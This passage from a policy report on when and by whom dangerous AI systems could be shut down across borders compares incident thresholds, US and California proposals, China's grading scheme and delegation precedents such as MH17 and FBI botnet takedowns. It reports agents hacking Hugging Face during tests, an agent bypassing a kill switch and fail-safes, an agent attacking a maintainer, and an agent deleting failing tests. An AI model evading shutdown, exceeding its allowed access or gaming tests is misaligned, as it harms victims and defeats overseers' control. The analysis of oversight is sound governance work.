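The assessor chooses one of three outcomes for each incident. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response. "Alert" means they should share information or help one another with capacity. "Discard" means no international response is necessary. Unless an immediate trigger applies, the assessor escalates an incident only if it causes harm of at least Level 4 and spreads across borders.

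Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten incidents and escalated five. Hackers linked to China had used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Grok users had made sexualised images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. OpenAI had disclosed that roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had funded fake news campaigns that used generative AI. A network of more than 280 websites, also linked to the GRU, had planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data.

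Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers needed less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database held about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The assessors discarded the remaining three cases. Police in India had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets fell under the military exclusion. OpenAI had allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but its AI had not caused the danger and was only a possible means of detecting it.

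#### Doubtful results

The paper reports weak spots in the framework and no outright misclassifications, but several of its results are hard to reconcile with the rules. The Grok images and the psychological harm both scored Level 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach Level 4 in any, and the framework has no rule for adding categories together. On a strict reading, both should have led to an alert. Gomez and colleagues escalated them instead because they judged the harm severe once they considered all the cases together. That judgement is reasonable, but a government that disliked the outcome could decide otherwise just as reasonably.

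The paper classifies the coding agent's case as a loss of control. The third criterion calls for immediate escalation of any loss of control by a developer, yet this case led only to an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so an assessor could not tell whether someone had lost control of it or had told it to attack. Hugging Face was in much the same position on July 16.

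The order of the criteria can also hide a near miss. The assessors discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed AI's role, so they never reached the criterion for near misses. In an emergency the cause is often uncertain for days, so it would be safer to keep such a case open.

The harm to ChatGPT users raises a different problem because it has no clear beginning or end. It constantly affects people in many countries, so it always meets the criterion for cross-border spread. Gomez and colleagues warn that treating such a condition as a permanent trigger would make escalation meaningless. They suggest copying banks, which tolerate a certain level of fraud and react when losses rise above it. The danger is greater with a delegate, because power meant to be temporary would never expire.

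Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who designed the framework also did the scoring. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. Their criticism of existing laws does not depend on the scores. California's current AI safety law, SB 53, and the EU's AI Act respond mostly after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then the thief may have made many copies.

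A good threshold also cannot make up for missing data. Developers usually see a dangerous event first and have the least incentive to report it. Sometimes even they see nothing. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems.

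A decision to escalate would also be separate from a decision to enforce, since escalating only means that governments start talking. Before a delegate could act, someone would have to identify the system and its operator and find a measure likely to stop the system.

### How China grades emergencies

China already has a general scheme for deciding who takes charge of an emergency. Officials sort natural disasters, accidents and public-health incidents into four grades, and the more serious the incident, the higher the level of government that takes command. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that mentions AI safety among the risks officials must prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks.

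The national plan does not set a separate numerical threshold for AI. Officials would probably have to treat many AI incidents as cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators to report them within four hours. China's cybersecurity standards committee has also published guidance on how generative AI providers should classify and grade incidents.

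In this system the same hierarchy receives the report, grades the incident and takes command. That saves time, because officials do not have to persuade a separate body to act. But no independent body has to confirm the grade first, and a local official who expects to be blamed has a reason to choose a lower one. Foreign governments would find it hard to rely on such a grade to trigger a shared delegate's power.

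### Three American proposals

In the United States, lawmakers, a company and a state government have each proposed a trigger. The proposals concern national or state power and would not authorise anyone to act for other countries, but they show different ways to arrange the same three steps.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would grant the power in advance and give it to the secretary of homeland security. The secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. An order would require a finding that at least one of four things had happened:

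- an AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the third ground requires harm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes an event similar to the first ground, in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch, bypassed several fail-safes and kept running until staff intervened by hand. The loss-of-control ground is very wide and, read literally, could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test when its user wanted it to fix the program. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, so a trivial incident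 should not lead to a shutdown, but it could still give the secretary grounds for an order.

The emergency power has an important gap because the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". A credible warning that a model is about to cause a disaster would not be enough unless another ground already applied. The bill does mention credible risks, but in a passage on the graduated measures that the department should consider requiring companies to prepare.

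A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic is promoting a bill under which the government would need a judge's permission to block an AI model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which draws on Politico's account of the text, adds that the injuries would have to be severe and the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escaped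 its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

Anthropic has an interest in this design because the Commerce Department suspended two of its models without a court order in June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the draft would also bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Anthropic says the draft represents the policy framework it has advocated since June.

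The framework's options for preventing overreach included a provisional remedy that an agency could impose when catastrophe was imminent, and that would lapse if a court did not uphold it within a set period (Anthropic, 2026). The draft, as Business Today describes it, does not let Commerce act alone even when catastrophe is imminent.

Going to a judge first need not take long. American federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The larger difficulty is that the department would have to persuade a judge that a disaster on this scale was imminent, perhaps with evidence that only the developer held.

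#### California's recommendations

California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* proposes the opposite order, in which officials act first and a court reviews their decision afterwards. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with its emergency office and outside experts, and Governor Newsom presented it on November 18. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order a halt if they had "compelling" evidence that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, or that people were at serious risk of losing control of it. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction.

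After each order, the emergency office would have to investigate and update its safety guidance. Officials could then learn from false alarms which kinds of evidence had misled them. Legislators would still have to define "compelling", because a judge might take it to mean close to proof, which officials rarely have in the first hours of an incident.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | California's report |
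|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment, at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or loss of control | Imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of three sources | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of loss of human control |
| Decider | Secretary of homeland security | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
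| Evidence | The secretary's finding that an incident has occurred; no stated standard of proof | The department's case to the judge, with findings from registered evaluators | "Compelling" evidence |
| Court role | Review after the order | Approval before the order | Review after the order |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order; up to $2 million a day for other violations | No reported figure; Anthropic's June framework favours fines that rise with repeated violations and global revenue | For the legislature to set |
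| Status in early December 2026 | In committee at the last report, on November 26 | Draft that Anthropic is circulating to lawmakers | Recommendation without legal force |

The figures in the first row can mislead because the AI Kill Switch Act counts harm that has already happened, while Anthropic's draft counts harm that is about to happen. If a model were helping someone finish a biological weapon that could kill thousands, a judge could suspend the model under Anthropic's draft before anyone died. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would have to wait for ten deaths or rely on one of the other grounds, none of which clearly covers a model doing what its user asked.

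Anthropic's numbers are close to the American norm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that US bills on advanced AI defined catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses similar figures to define the risks developers must assess and disclose. A high threshold makes more sense for that purpose than for an emergency order, because a brief suspension might be worth ordering over a risk that isn't grave enough to justify a slow and costly assessment.

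Under a fourth proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has done enough to reduce risk if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. This test uses no casualty figure. It may suit a review before release, but officials could hardly complete it in an afternoon. The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it, and Lau and colleagues report that she may proceed without her Republican partner.

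None of these proposals is law. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act's Democratic sponsor, and the Republican Brett Guthrie both support requiring a kill switch and saw a chance for some AI legislation before this Congress ends. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California legislators can introduce new bills from December 7. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign or veto them.

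### The Hugging Face intrusion under each proposal

It is doubtful whether any of the three proposals would have let the government stop OpenAI's agents in July.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to applying. Nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face, which fits the bill's loss-of-control ground, but the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as a test in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that its exercise was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

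The government would also have to show that the law covered OpenAI's models. An operator falls under the bill only if it offers the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The unreleased research model meets neither condition. GPT-5.6 Sol might not meet the revenue condition, depending on what "technology" means. If it means a particular model, a model released this year has no revenue from last year, and the law would not cover the newest systems when people know least about them. If it means a company's whole line of models, OpenAI would have qualified easily. The bill lets the secretary update these definitions by rule, so the department could settle the question without returning to Congress.

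Anthropic's draft would probably not have applied, because the intrusion came nowhere near $1 billion in damage or 50 severe injuries. The Commerce Department could have argued that several hundred agents able to break into one company posed an imminent danger to others, but a judge would have wanted evidence of the scale. It is also unclear whether the department could have asked for an internal test to stop, because Business Today describes only a power to block a model's "release or deployment". The ban on action by other agencies also covers development and internal use. If that account is precise, the draft would prevent most of the government from halting an internal test and would not clearly allow anyone else to do so.

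California's proposal fits the facts best. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), a serious risk of loss of control would qualify even without casualties, and the mandatory safety standards would apply during training and development as well as after release. However, the state would step in only if the company failed to contain its system, and OpenAI began containment on the day it connected the attack to its own agents.

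Even a power that covered the incident would have come late, because OpenAI made that connection only on July 20, a week after the break-in ended. Counted from that day, California's proposed 48-hour deadline would have expired on July 22, and the 15-day period in the AI Kill Switch Act would have ended on August 4.

A duty to report near misses might have made more difference. OpenAI discovered on July 5 that the agents had taken over an internal service. If the company had been required to report that within 48 hours, a regulator would have heard about it by July 7, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The regulator might have asked for better isolation or accepted OpenAI's assurances. Either way, someone outside the company would have known about the first incident when Hugging Face announced the second.

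### The US–China channel

The channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 covers only the first step of a trigger, letting one government tell the other that something has gone wrong. It does not set a shared threshold, appoint anyone to find the facts or oblige the government that receives a warning to act.

Suppose an American AI agent is damaging hospital systems in Shanghai. Chinese officials can disconnect the hospitals and use the channel to ask Washington for help, but they cannot shut down a server in Virginia. American officials can call the developer, but if it refuses to stop the agent, they need a domestic law to compel it, and the gap that allowed the July test to continue would remain. In the reverse case, China's government would have far more power over a Chinese developer, but the United States would have no say in whether Beijing used that power.

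Nuclear safety has a much more developed version of such a channel. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments then adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation may cross a border and affect them. This notice lets people downwind protect themselves, though the convention does not let a neighbour enter the reactor. Early notice of an AI incident could similarly let companies close a vulnerability or revoke stolen credentials. But an AI system leaves no radiation for a neighbour to measure, and a victim may detect an attack, as Hugging Face did, and still be unable to tell where it came from.

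The channel will therefore be only as good as the reports each government receives at home. American developers' main reporting duty currently comes from California. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Neither rule requires the report to go to the federal officials who would have to warn China.

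Four reporting duties would be necessary to supply the channel with information. Developers would have to report any incident that might cross a border to their national government within hours, and this duty would have to cover internal tests and near misses. Victims of suspected AI attacks would have to report to the same office, so that someone could match the two accounts. From July 16 to July 20, Hugging Face had the evidence of the attack and OpenAI had the records of the agents, but no official had both. Each government would then need a deadline for warning the other. The warning would have to include technical details that defenders could use, such as the addresses the agents were using and the vulnerabilities they had exploited.

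This last duty would meet the most resistance, because a rival could learn how to break into a network from a report on how an AI system did it. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' confidential reports from freedom-of-information laws, but it does not address whether the department could share them with a foreign government. Anthropic's framework would send incident reports to federal agencies and national laboratories, but it makes no provision for foreign governments either.

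Political tension can also close a channel when governments most need it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Governments could reduce this risk for AI incidents by letting technical staff exchange routine warnings without waiting for a minister to approve each one. But a warning can lead to the shutdown of an AI system only if the staff who receive it can reach an official with the legal power to order one.

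## Choosing the actor: a state, a public institute or a company

When several governments share the power to stop an AI system, they have to agree on who will use it. They could choose a state, a public body such as an AI safety institute, or a company. Four tests help them compare candidates:

1. **Technical capacity.** Can the candidate find the system, understand what it is doing and stop it without breaking other things?
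2. **Access.** Can it get to the model, the machines and the records within hours?
3. **Legal reach.** Can it compel whoever has to obey, such as the developer or the owner of the data centre?
4. **No stake in the outcome.** Would the candidate be equally well off whatever it found and whatever it shut down?

An authorising body can fix some of a delegate's weaknesses. Ireland can give a delegate legal authority to enter a Dublin data centre, and a delegate with too few engineers can hire more. A delegate's stake in the outcome is much harder to remove. In the block of flats, the plumber who fitted the leaking valve knows best how to close it, but he also has a reason to blame the owner for breaking it.

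The United States, China and the leading developers have the most capacity, access and legal reach, at least over their own systems, but they also have the largest stake in the decisions. Most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is in the companies that build it, as Fortune (2026) noted in a commentary on the FRONTIER Act. Those companies also have the records and can switch their systems off, but a shutdown costs them money and may expose their mistakes. The US and Chinese governments can each compel their own developers, but *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that both put national advantage ahead of cooperation. Neither government is likely to trust the other's agencies to judge when a model has to go offline.

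### A state: the Netherlands after MH17

On July 17, 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where the government was fighting Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died, about two-thirds of them Dutch. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the country where an aircraft crashes normally investigates the cause, but it may transfer the task to another country. Ukraine asked the Netherlands to take over, and the two sides recorded the transfer on July 23, six days after the crash.

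The Dutch Safety Board's *Questions and answers concerning the investigation into flight MH17* gives two reasons for Ukraine's request that the Netherlands lead the investigation: the flight had left from Amsterdam, and many of the dead were Dutch. Ukraine probably also asked because it was a party to the war and had been responsible for the airspace, so an investigation it led would have convinced few people outside the country.

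Ukraine delegated a narrow task to the Dutch Safety Board, which led the inquiry into the cause, coordinated the foreign investigators and wrote the reports. Ukraine kept the right to take part, FlightGlobal reported, and other countries, including Russia, Malaysia and the United States, also contributed. Countries with a formal role had 60 days to comment on the draft final report.

The transfer did not cover guilt or liability, which ICAO's rules keep out of safety investigations. For the criminal case, the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine agreed on August 7 to form a joint investigation team, according to *Joint investigation into Flight MH17* (2014), a statement from the Dutch national prosecutors (Landelijk Parket). A trial in a Dutch court needed another agreement, which Kyiv Post's *UNIAN* reported later.

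Ukraine also could not give the Dutch safe access to the wreckage, because it did not control the area. Its parliament approved the Dutch and Australian mission on July 31, with 324 votes in favour according to a post by Australia's foreign minister (NL Times, 2014), but the vote did not make the site safer. The board initially worked from the flight recorders, radar data and satellite images. An AI delegate could face the same problem if a government invited it to shut down servers in a region the government had lost to rebels.

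The Netherlands had a stake in learning what had happened, but no obvious reason to prefer one culprit. The Dutch Safety Board's findings support this to some extent. In *Crash MH17, 17 July 2014*, the board concluded that a Buk missile system had fired from a 320-square-kilometre area of eastern Ukraine. It also criticised Ukraine, which had appointed it, finding that the country had sufficient reason to close the airspace. The board left the exact launch site for others to determine because that was outside its mandate.

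The board had to judge whether its own country, the Netherlands, had a duty to advise Malaysia Airlines, or the Dutch airline KLM, which shared the flight, about the route. It found no such duty. That may well be correct, but a board from another country could have said so with more authority.

MH17 therefore supports choosing a state with many victims to establish the facts of an AI incident. It is weaker support for letting that state order shutdowns, since the Dutch board could not compel anyone to act. If an AI agent has just disabled a country's hospitals, that country's government will be under pressure to shut down too much. States with a stake in the outcome have led enforcement before, as Australia did in neighbouring East Timor in 1999, but a body that authorises such a state would need to limit the state's power tightly.

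### A public institute with a crisis mandate

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House in March 2026, proposed giving AI safety institutes formal roles in crisis response in addition to their research, along with the money and political standing to carry out those roles. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and they work together in an international network. They already have research partnerships with one another and agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack.

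Emergency powers are a separate part of the proposal. Governments would write them in advance, with triggers, court oversight and transparency. They would include powers to demand data quickly and to temporarily restrict a system's operation. Wilkinson and colleagues do not say that the institute should hold these powers, so a government could leave the power to restrict systems with a minister and have the institute advise.

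Part of their evidence comes from WannaCry, malicious software that in May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted hospitals across England. Chatham House credits the technical reputation of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then very new, with letting it coordinate the response. The case shows that experts can win cooperation quickly, but it offers little evidence about enforcement, because the centre coordinated organisations that wanted help and did not have to overrule a company that refused. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

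Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart is ready to be a delegate. The British institute can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees, and it has no statutory power to order a shutdown. The American centre cannot restrict a model either. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute, and in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American centre. By comparison, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

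More money would improve an institute's technical capacity, and a statute could give it access and legal authority at home, but it would still belong to a government with interests of its own. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that Britain promised AI regulation and then focused on attracting American investment. A British institute might hesitate to shut down an American company's system if the company was about to build data centres in Britain.

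Giving the institutes the power to punish developers by taking models offline may also make developers less willing to show them unreleased models, which they now do voluntarily. The United States deals with this problem in aviation by having the National Transportation Safety Board investigate crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration enforce the rules. An AI institute could likewise advise a separate agency that gives the orders, though that agency would need enough engineers of its own to question the advice.

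### A company or police force acting under a court order

Courts have let private companies disrupt criminals' computer networks for more than a decade. The usual target is a botnet, a group of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The company brings an ordinary lawsuit, for example over misuse of its trademarks or damage to its customers' computers, and asks the judge for an emergency order.

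Microsoft's 2014 case against No-IP shows how this works and how it can go wrong. No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, let people give a fixed web address to a home computer whose numerical address kept changing. Criminals were using it to control infected machines. On June 19, Microsoft sued Vitalwerks and two men in a federal court in Nevada and asked the judge to issue an order before Vitalwerks could respond. The judge granted the request on June 26.

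The order redirected traffic for 23 of No-IP's domains to Microsoft, which was supposed to block the malicious addresses and let everything else through. American court rules limit such emergency orders to 14 days unless the court extends the order or the other side agrees to a longer period. The applicant must normally put up security in case the order proves wrongful, and the other side can ask the judge at short notice to lift it.

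Microsoft took over the traffic on June 30 and blocked many legitimate users along with the criminals. No-IP estimated that the disruption affected about 4 million addresses belonging to 1.8 million customers. Microsoft returned the domains within days. On July 9 the companies settled, and Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly taken part in the crime.

Few companies had more technical capacity than Microsoft, but the judge had heard only Microsoft's account of what its systems could handle. The case also differs from delegation because Microsoft was enforcing its own legal rights. Microsoft chose whom to target and when, and no public authority had asked it to act on behalf of others.

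The FBI ran a more careful operation in 2021. Early that year, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into servers running its Exchange email software. They left behind web shells, small programs that let them come back. The FBI's affidavit cited reports that hackers had compromised the servers of at least 60,000 Microsoft customers worldwide. Many owners cleaned their machines, but at the end of March hundreds of web shells remained on American servers. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) contains the court papers, which show how the FBI removed one group's remaining web shells:

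1. An FBI agent applied for a warrant from a federal magistrate judge in Texas. Under Rule 41 of the federal criminal procedure rules, one judge can authorise remote searches in many places if a computer crime has damaged machines in five or more judicial districts.
2. The warrant listed the location of each web shell. It let the FBI copy and delete these programs but not copy anything else or change how the servers worked.
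3. The FBI asked for 14 days from April 9, the longest period that *Rule 41* of the Rules of Criminal Procedure allows for carrying out a warrant.
4. Agents tested the delete command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert. They then entered the victims' servers through the web shells, saved a copy of each one as evidence and deleted it.
5. The FBI could delay telling the owners for up to 30 days. In fact the department announced the operation on April 13, and the FBI set out to email the owners or reach them through their internet providers.

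The owners had not consented (TechTarget, *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*). According to the affidavit, most of them were unlikely to remove the web shells themselves, because the shells were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill. The operation was also narrow, since the FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious software (Justice Department, 2021).

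The FBI has since used the same rule. In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, an agent asked the same Texas court for permission to act on home and small-office routers that state-sponsored hackers had turned into a botnet.

This procedure would suit some AI incidents, particularly if investigators could list the infected machines and test a fix. But the 2021 warrant covered only servers in the United States, and the rule requires an investigation into a computer crime in which a person deliberately broke in or sent harmful code. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no human had told them to, so prosecutors could have struggled to identify a crime that fitted the rule. An AI agent that changes its behaviour would also be harder to remove than a file that stays where the hackers left it.

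### The developer, a rival or an outside evaluator

A government that wants a private delegate in an AI incident has three main candidates. The table describes each one before it has received any special power.

| Candidate | Technical capacity | Access | Legal reach | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer whose system caused the incident | Highest for that system | Full access on its own machines | Its own machines and its contracts with customers | Fines, lawsuits and lost sales |
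| Rival developer | High, but without knowledge of that system | None | None | New customers and a competitor's secrets |
| Outside evaluator | Good at testing, mostly untried at shutdowns | Whatever the developer agreed to | None | Continued access and sometimes payment |

#### The developer

A developer needs no authorisation to stop a system on its own machines. It would need delegated power only if the system had spread beyond them, for instance if agents had copied themselves to rented servers in several countries. The developer's engineers would be the best people to recognise the copies, but they would be handling evidence against their employer.

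OpenAI already faces that conflict. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued the company in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested that claim. Still, a company facing such a lawsuit has reason to delete the copies quickly and say little about them afterwards. The developer should therefore take orders from a public delegate, which would preserve the logs and a copy of the system before anyone deleted it, as the FBI did with the web shells.

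#### A rival developer

Few engineers outside OpenAI could understand an OpenAI model quickly, and some of them work for Anthropic or Google. But their employers would gain customers from a long shutdown, and the engineers might learn how the model was built. Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture even from the evaluators it gives the most access, so it would be very unlikely to show those details to a competitor.

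Competition law is a further obstacle. The American Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit companies from making agreements that unduly restrict competition. If three developers agreed among themselves to take a fourth one's model offline, they would look like a cartel even if they had good reason to fear the model. A government order would reduce the legal risk, and a statute that exempted the operation would reduce it further.

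Antitrust regulators can move quickly when rivals need to cooperate. In April 2020 the US Justice Department told several medical suppliers that it did not intend to challenge their joint work, under government direction, to distribute protective equipment for Covid-19. The department had promised to answer such requests within seven days. Seven days is slow for an AI incident, so an authorising body would need to obtain the clearance beforehand. It would also need to forbid the companies from discussing prices, customers or future models.

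Companies may be tempted to use safety to restrain their rivals. The Decoder reports that leaders of several companies acknowledged in a joint statement that each faces pressure not to slow down alone. A company with enforcement power would escape some of that pressure if it could slow a competitor. It would be safer for a rival to act only as a supplier, for example by giving the victim a model without the safety filters that stopped commercial models from helping Hugging Face analyse the attack.

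#### An outside evaluator

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an external auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

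There is a good argument for having such people inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened earlier in development. An evaluator inside OpenAI in early July might have questioned the decision to resume the hacking tests.

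Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying out its pledge. Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

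In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and stated that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Other governments would have to do the same if they relied on METR to justify a shutdown.

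On November 16, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their access as deep and covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. One outside researcher told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

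The terms on publication would be especially awkward in an emergency. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication. That is normal for an ordinary software flaw, but an evaluator who discovers an attack in progress needs a clear right to warn the victim and the authorities at once. A law would protect that right better than a contract with the developer.

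Some evaluators also depend on the companies for money. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to return. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first gave the outside researchers two days on site and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

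Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

Legislation is starting to support outside assessment of AI developers. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks its signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access. These rules help outsiders examine what developers are doing but give them no power to stop it. Apollo Research itself warns in *Principles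 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies give its findings little weight in their decisions.

An evaluator is therefore better suited to establishing the facts than to holding the delegated power. A public institute could hold that power, take evidence from evaluators and order the developer's engineers to carry out the shutdown. Each would do the part it is best placed to do, and the company under investigation would not decide when the danger had passed.

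For the governments that signed the Paris Declaration, Britain's institute is a plausible first choice because it has experience testing advanced models. Parliament would have to give it enforcement power in Britain, and the other signatories would have to admit it to their data centres. Because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the governments should name a second delegate for incidents that involve a British developer. France could provide that delegate if it stood aside when the system came from Mistral, the AI developer in Paris.

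## What the mandate permits and forbids

If the governments that signed the Paris Declaration chose Britain's AI Security Institute as their delegate, they would still need a mandate to tell it what it may do. A mandate has five parts. The *aim* is the result the delegate must achieve. The *permitted measures* are the steps it may take, and the *targets* are the people, accounts or machines it may take them against. The *geographic reach* is where it may act. The *prohibitions* rule out steps that the rest of the text might seem to allow.

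The caretaker's aim in the block of flats is to stop the leak. He may unlock the door and close the valve. His target is that valve, and his reach is one flat. The ban on touching anything else matters if the valve has rusted open, because he might otherwise decide to knock down a wall to stop the leak.

### "All necessary measures" in Libya

In February 2011 Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, sent his army against an uprising. By mid-March his forces were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi. On March 17 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining.

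The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011) contains the full text of the resolution. In paragraph 4, the Council authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas "under threat of attack" in Libya, and asked them to inform the Secretary-General immediately of what they did. The paragraph's only prohibition was on "a foreign occupation force of any form". The aim and the reach were fairly clear, but the measures were open-ended and the paragraph named no targets.

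On the night of the vote, Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution, how, or within what limits. India's representative also wanted to know who would enforce it, and Brazil's warned that force could do civilians more harm than good. Germany's ambassador said the Council meant to tell Qaddafi that he must give up power immediately, although the resolution did not demand this.

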